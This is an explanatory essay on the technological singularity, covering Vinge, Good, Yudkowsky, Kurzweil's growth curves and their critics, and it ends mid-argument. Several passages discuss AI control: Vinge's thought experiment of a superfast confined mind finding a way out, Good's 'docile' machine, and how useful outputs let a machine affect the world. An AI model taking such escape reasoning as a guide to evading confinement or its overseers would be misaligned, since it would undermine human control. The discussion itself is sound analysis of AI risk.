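# The technological singularity and its link to fears of dangerous robots and lost privacy

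## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which intelligence greater than any human's drives technological change so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. In most accounts, that intelligence is artificial. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) popularized the term in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that such intelligence could also come from computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human intellect.

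Writers have used the word "singularity" for many other things. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings. One of them, the "inflexion point", is the moment when technological change stops speeding up and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Another is progress in some field becoming infinite within a finite time, which Sandberg noted few people, if any, find plausible. He grouped the main uses into three: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion.

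### Three ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, had already made the same division in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. For each school he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

The core claim of accelerating change is that technology feeds on itself, so the coming decades will bring more change than the past ones did, although people expect about the same amount. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

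The horizon idea starts from the fact that human brains have produced all technology so far. On this view, once technology produces something smarter, the future becomes different in kind from the past. In the strong form of this view, nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what a much smarter mind would do requires being as smart as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play chess at its level. He credits the horizon idea to Vinge, who called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded".

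The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers build even smarter ones. In the strong version of the claim, this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Intelligence would then rise, though not necessarily smoothly, well past human level before physical limits stopped it.

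The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky showed this using Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles at a regular interval. If a forecaster extends that law to 2099, past the arrival of AI smarter than people, the forecast is worthless on the strong horizon view, because people cannot outguess a superior mind. On the strong explosion view, the forecast rate is far too slow, because the engineers behind each doubling would now think at the speed of transistors. Any date taken from Kurzweil's curve for something after that arrival depends on the curve keeping its shape through the event that Vinge and Good expected to break it.

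Vinge thought trend curves were informative up to the singularity but not beyond it. He used the steady trend in computer hardware to estimate its date, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not hold the strong claim consistently. The same essay discusses human extinction as one possible outcome and argues that people can still choose the starting conditions, which would be pointless advice if no choice made any outcome more likely than another.

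On the Extropians email list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated how much of Vinge's idea remains without its strong version. Vinge replied with two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped for something more definite, complained that this said little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do. Hal Finney criticized the popular comparison of people facing a superintelligence to insects facing people. He pointed out that insects understand nothing about humans, yet butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and roaches have long thrived around people. A simple creature can get a far more complex one roughly right on the matters that affect it. That seems enough to reject the claim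 of "absolutely unpredictable" without refuting Vinge's two points.

Philosophers have mostly used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) treats this as the core sense of the word, between a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable results) and a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers used the two terms interchangeably. They are arguably distinct, because an intelligence explosion is a mechanism that might bring about a singularity, and a person can doubt that mechanism while still expecting technology to advance too fast for anyone to follow.

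### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having an ordinary finite value. One example is 1/(T − t), where t is the current time and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the result grows without limit. At t = T, the result is undefined. People often confuse this hyperbolic growth with exponential growth, such as 2^t, which is finite at every date. The table compares the two, with T at year 10.

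| Year (t) | 2^t | Years until it doubles | 1/(10 − t) | Years until it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 9.99 | 1,017 | 1 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 9.999 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| 9.9999 | 1,024 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | no value | none |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | none | none |

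The exponential gets very large, but it is finite in year 20 and in every year after that. No year on it is special, because it is always twice what it was twelve months earlier. The "knee" where a plotted exponential seems to take off moves whenever someone rescales the vertical axis. The hyperbolic quantity trails the exponential until the last nine hours or so of year 10, then overtakes it and grows past every finite value. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from year 0, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and this endless series adds up to exactly 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

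The two differ in the strength of the feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, starts from the standard equation in which AI capability, A, grows at a rate of k × A^p, where k is a constant. If p is 1, the rate of growth is proportional to A, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its rate of growth, and the curve approaches a vertical line at a finite date. The quantity 1/(10 − t) is the case where k is 1 and p is 2.

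The paper also describes a narrow class of curves that grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite at a finite time. If A grows at the rate A × log A, its growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Evidence of faster-than-exponential growth is therefore not enough to show that a singularity will occur at a particular date. Under Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg summarizes it, technologies improve exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This curve also stays finite on every date, so the growth law most closely tied to the word "singularity" in popular writing contains no singularity in the mathematical sense.

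Chalmers's "speed explosion" is an example of truly hyperbolic growth. Suppose computer speed doubles every time the designers do two years of work, and the designers are human-level AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite. Chalmers notes that either speed or intelligence could explode without the other.

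The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that faster designers shorten the next doubling time in proportion. Hanson disputed this assumption in the 1998 debate with Finney and colleagues. He argued that many more people had gone into hardware research over the previous half-century without doubling times shrinking to match, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers next year to halve the next doubling time. Hanson was quoting Yudkowsky's version of the argument, and Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario.

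Physicists use the word a little differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. When a theory's equations produce an infinity, physicists often take it as a sign that the theory no longer applies and that something it leaves out must take over. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends treating growth models the same way. A hyperbola may fit the rise of AI well across many orders of magnitude and then fail before T, just as an exponential often fits the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. Vinge's phrase about discarding our models is much closer to the physicists' sense than to the mathematical one.

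Almost nobody who predicts a singularity claims that anything will grow to infinity, so showing that this is impossible does not refute the prediction. The computer scientist Ed Felten acknowledged this in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that a literal singularity would need doubling times that fall to zero, and that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that. He also said that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Such a rise has to end eventually, but Christiano argued that most people would call it a singularity if growth rates first climbed far above today's. On that reading, the useful question is how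 much further growth rates can rise.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Three other terms often stand in for "singularity", and each means something narrower.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Reaching that level would not guarantee rapid further progress. Machines might stall there or improve gradually, as cars do. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He treats each step up the scale as a separate premise that can be doubted on its own.

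Superintelligence, the top of the scale, is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual activity. Vinge distinguished a weaker kind, which only thinks faster than a person, from strong superhumanity, which thinks in a qualitatively better way. A human-equivalent mind running a million times faster than a person would live through a subjective year in about half a minute. It could do a great deal in that time, but a person could have had each of its thoughts. Vinge compared this to running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. He thought most people who speculated about superintelligence implicitly assumed the weaker kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what a singularity would bring.

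Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. But superintelligence and the singularity are not the same thing. If people reached superintelligence over two centuries of steady work, with time to adapt at each step, it would hardly be a singularity, because people would have kept up with the change.

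Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon stop. In that broad sense it has already started. Researchers have used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic on which neural networks run, and to help write the code of new AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which this feedback is strong enough to make capability shoot upward. Sandberg points out that such a takeoff might happen inside one machine or small group, or across the whole economy, and on the timescale of computers or of history.

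Robots and cameras are part of the popular picture of the singularity, though none of these definitions includes them. Robots are part of it because the idea concerns machines that people cannot control, and fiction had long given such machines bodies. Vinge discussed Asimov's Laws, the rules of conduct that the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, and argued that a machine bound by rules strict enough to be safe would be outcompeted by more dangerous machines without such rules. Chalmers listed "an arms race of warring machines" among the possible dangers. The link to surveillance comes from computing. Vinge thought a singularity might emerge from networks that reach into everyday devices, and such devices can also record the people around them. Better software can extract more information from those records, and a government afraid of what some future technology could do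 may want to watch everyone able to build it. Evidence can help answer two questions: whether a singularity would need robots or make them more dangerous than they already are, and whether the loss of privacy depends on a singularity or proceeds without one.

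## Who proposed the idea, and what did they argue?

Histories of the idea usually begin with a remark by John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In 1958, the year after von Neumann died, his fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute recalling a conversation about how technology and ways of life kept changing faster. Ulam wrote that humanity therefore seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on as people knew it. Vinge quotes the passage in his 1993 essay.

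Von Neumann's remark is one sentence, paraphrased after the event, and people have since read a good deal into it. The Long Now Foundation's summary of a 2004 talk by the novelist Bruce Sterling credits von Neumann with the idea of change "beyond social control or even comprehension". The sentence Vinge quotes doesn't mention control or comprehension. Vinge noticed that it doesn't mention intelligent machines either. He thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, which Vinge believed could bring only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. Sterling said this sounded like a great description of the present.

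### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, applied the idea to machines. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he said that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The most quoted version comes from his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good devoted only about four pages of it to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and about twenty to "cell assemblies", groups of brain cells that act together.

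His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

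Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

An article on Gizmodo calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof". The first three steps do amount to a proof, because a machine that beats everybody at every intellectual activity must, by definition, beat them at designing machines. The explosion follows only if much better machines are possible and each improvement makes the next one reachable. If design gets harder faster than the designers get cleverer, each new machine will improve less on the one before, and progress will slow. Good also starts with a machine already far above the cleverest person, and his definition doesn't explain how anyone would get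 there from a machine that is merely as clever as a person.

Good's condition was that the machine be docile enough to explain how people could control it. But people could trust that explanation only if the machine was already cooperative, so Good was assuming much of the control that the explanation was supposed to provide.

Vinge complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". This is a fair criticism of the famous passage, but Good had discussed the danger in his 1959 lecture. He said then that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Yet he opened the 1965 paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

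### How Vinge came to his dates

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. One of his first published stories, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about raising intelligence by connecting a brain to a computer. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his university web page, Vinge calls a January 1983 opinion column in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He thought science-fiction writers had felt the problem before other people because they were trying to write specific stories about what technology might do. They had once been able to set their wilder fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

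Vinge's 1993 essay, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, predicted that the singularity would occur between 2005 and 2030. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years, and he gave specific dates to avoid doing the same.

Vinge based his range of dates on estimates of computer hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated when computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's figure of ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range.

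The workshop was far from unanimous, though. One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap would take about 20 years and closing the second about 66. The same hardware trend would therefore bring computers level with the brain around 2012 or around 2058, depending on how much computing a neuron does, which nobody at the workshop knew.

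Vinge also didn't think hardware was enough. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only on computers substantially more powerful than a brain. He didn't say how long those false starts would take, which makes his latest date, 2030, look rather confident.

### Four routes, mostly on one road

Vinge also drew confidence from the number of possible routes to superhuman intelligence. If AI failed, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology might still succeed.

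Several independent routes would make success more likely than any single one. But Vinge says that all of them except the biological one depend on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay three at once. The network route also has a problem of definition. In the 1998 email debate, Damien Sullivan told Finney and colleagues that companies and markets already do things no individual can fully understand, such as building a Boeing 747. By that reasoning, a gentle version of the singularity is already under way. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference telling him that it had happened centuries ago. If a well-run company counts as a superhuman intelligence, then superhuman intelligence doesn't cause the break with the past that Vinge predicted.

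Vinge expected that break to be sudden, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the real world, while people can do so in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a machine that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. The triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". Before that, he expected more gradual signs, with automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever more quickly.

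### Does competition make it inevitable?

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. More recently, Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* repeats this reasoning, arguing that because governments and companies compete, their engineers will build ever smarter machines to outperform opponents and maximize their own gain.

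Competition is a good explanation of why restraint is hard, but as an argument for inevitability it conflicts with another of Vinge's beliefs. People race for things they expect to own, and Vinge insisted that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the winner of the race would gain no lasting advantage. A government that believed him would have no selfish reason to take the final step, and no reason to fear losing the race except the danger to everyone.

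The argument can be repaired in two plausible ways, but both depend on people being ignorant or overconfident. Perhaps nobody knows which step is the final one, so competitors keep making small, profitable improvements, none of which looks fatal, until they go too far. Or perhaps some of them believe that they can keep control when their rivals could not. Vinge, however, had claimed that the race would go on even if every government understood the danger. If ignorance drives the race, better knowledge of where the danger begins could slow it.

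History doesn't support the claim that useful weapons always get built, or that bans always work. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them and secretly expanded its own program. A ban may also delay what it can't prevent, and a delay of a few decades is worth having if people use the time to prepare. Vinge thought that people could influence how the singularity began. Competition also can't make an impossible project possible, which is why he needed the words "if it can happen".

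### Confinement, rules and amplified people

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming, but thought that people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. You would surely think of a way out within several years of your own time, and five such years would feel like less than three minutes to your masters.

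The point about time is strong because human supervisors could not react at that speed. But extra time helps a prisoner only if a way out exists. The strength of the analogy depends on how the house is built and how much the masters let in and out, and Vinge didn't discuss either. He may still be right in practice, because a machine is useful only if people act on what it produces, so every useful output gives it a way to affect the outside world.

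Vinge objected to built-in rules on the grounds that competition would favor machines without them. This repeats the argument about bans and has the same weakness. Buyers will pay for fewer restrictions only as long as they expect the machine to keep serving them.

With bans and confinement ruled out, Vinge turned to what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people more capable. He thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because the human brain had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. He reckoned that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to enter teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, combine artists' taste with computer graphics, and design interfaces that didn't tie people to a desk.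 He thought the internet was the fastest-moving project of this kind and that people vastly underestimated it.

He also discussed wiring computers to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes with great precision.

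Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safe alternative to AI, but admitted that he couldn't show it. He warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans had evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human. He claimed only that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

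### From human level to superhuman

Good's definition left out the step from a machine that matches people to one that far surpasses them. Vinge addressed that step in one sentence, writing that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can build more intelligent beings shortly afterwards.

Once a program thinks as well as a person, faster hardware lets it think faster, and its owners can run many copies. This is only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, and his example of a speeded-up dog shows why speed alone may never produce the strong kind. Fast human-level machines would therefore still have to work out how to design better minds. Billions of human-level minds already exist, and none has yet designed a more intelligent one. Many very fast ones might well succeed, though they would still have to wait for the results of any physical experiments.

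Hanson argued in the 1998 debate that there seemed to be no direct link between the speed of a society's processors and the speed of its growth. He observed that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, while a century of much faster computing machines had barely raised the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers had been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. On current trends, he said, they would make up most of it within a few decades, and after that they might exceed the power of human brains by thousands or millions of times. Hanson accepted much of this, but he calculated that the world's thinking power would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

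Finney's answer weakens Hanson's evidence, since a large input can have a large effect even when a small one doesn't. It would also be surprising if the human brain, which evolved to fit through a birth canal and run on food, were the most intelligent thing physics allows. That is a reason to expect superhuman machines to be possible. But Vinge's claim about timing, "shortly," still needs a separate argument about how quickly improvement gets harder, and his essay doesn't contain one.

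### How Vinge would know he was wrong

In 1993 Vinge described what would happen if his prediction was wrong. If the skeptics about machine intelligence were right, or if neurons were far more powerful than most people believed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have superb signal processing, but no machine would ever "wake up". The period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

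In 1998 Vinge ranked the possible outcomes, though he called betting on them "really foolish". His first bet was a very sudden takeoff among large numbers of small networked devices. His second was no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Amplified humans tied for third with a gradual merging of people and machines into a kind of global organism. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* defined a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, with its exact beginning and end open to debate, and a hard takeoff as one that is much quicker.

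Vinge (2007) gives the fullest account in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. In this scenario, large software projects to exploit powerful hardware fail "in more and more spectacular ways", until some failures are too deep for any amount of money to hide. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's Law ends for lack of demand, although physics would have allowed it to continue. Data storage is among the last things to stop improving, so people end up with enormous databases and no software that can make good use of them. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the singularity was.

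These predictions are useful because people can check them before 2040. Buyers and engineers would notice falling demand for advanced chips, for example, or programming that never gets beyond human software engineering. Vinge's two accounts differ on why hardware progress stops. In the 1993 account, the direct cause is the inability to automate design, while in the 2007 account, bad software destroys the market for hardware.

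He then sketched three long-term futures without a singularity. The first is a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, which he thought environmental stress could make worse. The second is a golden age, in which population gently declines and everybody reaches a high standard of living. The third, which he called the Wheel of Time, is a cycle in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this much more plausible than the golden age, and wanted self-sufficient settlements in space so that one disaster could not wipe out humanity. Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, barring catastrophe. But a future without it was not reassuring either, since humanity would face its old dangers without superhuman help.

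### From an essay to a movement

Vinge wrote that despite his technological optimism, he would rather view these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Other people wanted them to happen sooner. In 1991 Mark Plus, a member of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept. The word later came to mean an activist who works to bring a singularity about and make it go well.

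Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most energetic of them. In the 1998 debate he wrote that, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. In 2000 he set out the principles of singularitarianism and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he turned from building powerful AI to making it friendly. Good had expressed the same concern in 1959, when he said that people must give the machines the right aim.

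Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a much larger audience. The next year, the institute helped organize the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University. The conference ran annually until 2012 and brought together researchers, investors and enthusiasts. In 2009, Singularity University opened at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, with support from NASA and several technologists. Despite its name, it mostly offered entrepreneurs and executives short courses on preparing for accelerating change. Vinge gave a talk there on group minds in 2012.

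Critics distrusted the enthusiasm for the singularity. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called it "the rapture for nerds", and the journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that it was a religious vision rather than a scientific one. The comparison may well explain why some people found the idea attractive, but it is irrelevant to whether machines could improve themselves in the way Good described. It also fits Yudkowsky's institute poorly after he changed his mind, since by then he was warning that the singularity could go badly wrong. At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

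## Do long-run growth curves show that a singularity is coming?

The best-known argument that puts a date on the singularity is based on Ray Kurzweil's charts of the cost of computing, the growth of the internet and even the pace of evolution. He concluded that all of these trends were accelerating in a regular way that forecasters could extrapolate.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) bases the law on two kinds of feedback. In the first, each stage supplies the tools for the next, a loop Kurzweil traced back to biological evolution. In the second, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself rises.

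Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought after adjusting for inflation. The points curved upward on a scale where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

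Kurzweil claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. This is much harder to check than growth in computing power, because people can count calculations per second but have no agreed way to count years of progress.

To explain the computing curve, he built a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that W grows at a rate proportional to W, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and adds to the gain in knowledge, the growth becomes doubly exponential. (The formula he printed for this case contains a slip. It has t squared in the exponent, which is slower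 than a double exponential, though his equations do give one.)

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Suppose V rises only with the square root of W, so that engineers must know four times as much to double what $1,000 buys. The same feedback then makes V rise by the same amount every year. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But he chose the model to match the twentieth-century record, so that record can't be used to test it. Spending on computers also can't outgrow the economy forever.

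### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

To link computing power to human-level AI, Kurzweil estimated in 2001 how much computing the brain does. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His curve projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. Like the estimates behind Vinge's dates, this one could be far off, but if the computing power $1,000 buys doubles every year, an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the date by only ten years.

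In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) acknowledged that hardware would not be enough, and he counted on scientists to work out how the brain operates and copy it. He wrote that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He therefore expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He thought that by the end of that decade computers would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough for a judge to take them for people. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his bolder prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

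This step is mostly assumption. Finer scans show more of the brain's wiring, but nobody has measured how fast they lead to an understanding of thought. The date could still be right for a different reason. Developers trained the language models of the 2020s on huge amounts of text, which is closer to another route he suggested in 2001, when he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s.

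The step from 2029 to 2045 rests on a calculation of how much computing power would be available. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports the 2005 forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, equal to ten billion human brains at 10^16 each. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computers, it buys a billion times as much. Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

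Kurzweil's threshold of a billion reflects his judgment about what counts as a profound change, and can't be derived from the curve. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group's outline of the argument, notes that he expected each year's new computers to match all living human brains by the early 2030s. He didn't count that as a singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. With a threshold of a thousand, the same curve would have put the singularity in the second half of the 2030s.

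Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the 2045 date but describes the event differently. According to the publisher's summary, he forecasts that people will by then connect their brains directly to AI and increase their intelligence a millionfold. USC quotes him as promising a billionfold gain from the same merger by the same year. The two figures are ten doublings apart, which ought to move the date by several years.

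### S-curves and the missing knee

The physicist Theodore Modis argued in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. Modis had studied accelerating change before he read Kurzweil, and had avoided singularity enthusiasts because they sounded unscientific to him.

Modis used this to dispute Kurzweil's claim that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential starts to look explosive. He calculated that the knee of an S-curve can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. A standard S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 13% the curve is already 13% below the exponential and can rise only about eightfold. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis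 puts the remaining growth at one order of magnitude, or roughly tenfold. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected the machine part of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2100.

Kurzweil had already accepted in 2001 that each technology follows an S-curve. He argued that the overall trend stays exponential because a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits, as had happened four times in computing. Those four replacements are good evidence that the end of one technology need not end the trend, but they don't guarantee that the next replacement will arrive on time. He also agreed that physics sets a final limit, but calculated that it would not matter before 2100. The two men therefore disagree about how high the limit is, and the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about that.

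Modis's eightfold limit also depends on the curve having a knee. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, objected that an exponential curve doesn't have one. If he is right, Kurzweil had no grounds for saying that technology had reached a special point on its curve, and Modis had no grounds for placing technology near 13% of its ceiling.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" but defended the idea of a knee in the curve by pointing to the consequences of growth. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew by the same proportion, from 10 million to 80 million, and changed the world. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the knee depend on what people notice and use, so a forecaster needs separate evidence about when computing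 power becomes transformative.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) illustrates the knee of an exponential curve with lily pads that keep doubling on a lake. They cover less than 1% of the lake when its owner goes on vacation, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The last doublings are dramatic because the lake is finite, and for the same reason the pads cannot double an eighth time.

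### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it was until the next one. Complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line.

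The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked the milestones to suit himself. Several are simply branches on the human family tree, such as primates and hominids, and Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar branches. In the book, Kurzweil addresses the charge of hand-picking by also plotting fifteen lists of key events from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These events followed the same line, with some scatter.

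The fifteen lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil invented the pattern, but they are weaker evidence against a bias that all the compilers share. They all lived in modern times, knew recent history in more detail than ancient history, and were interested in how humans came about. Two of the lists are also by the same person, Modis. The chart's design helps produce the pattern too. For any milestone on it, the next one is also in the past, so the gap between them can't be longer than the age of the earlier one. This forces the gaps to shrink toward the present, whichever events a compiler chooses.

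Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his blog essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that such a chart puts the singularity at "now" no matter when someone draws it. He imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing one in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then.

Suppose, for example, that historians in 1800 and in 2000 each list seven milestones, with every milestone half as old as the one before, because the historians remember more of the recent past.

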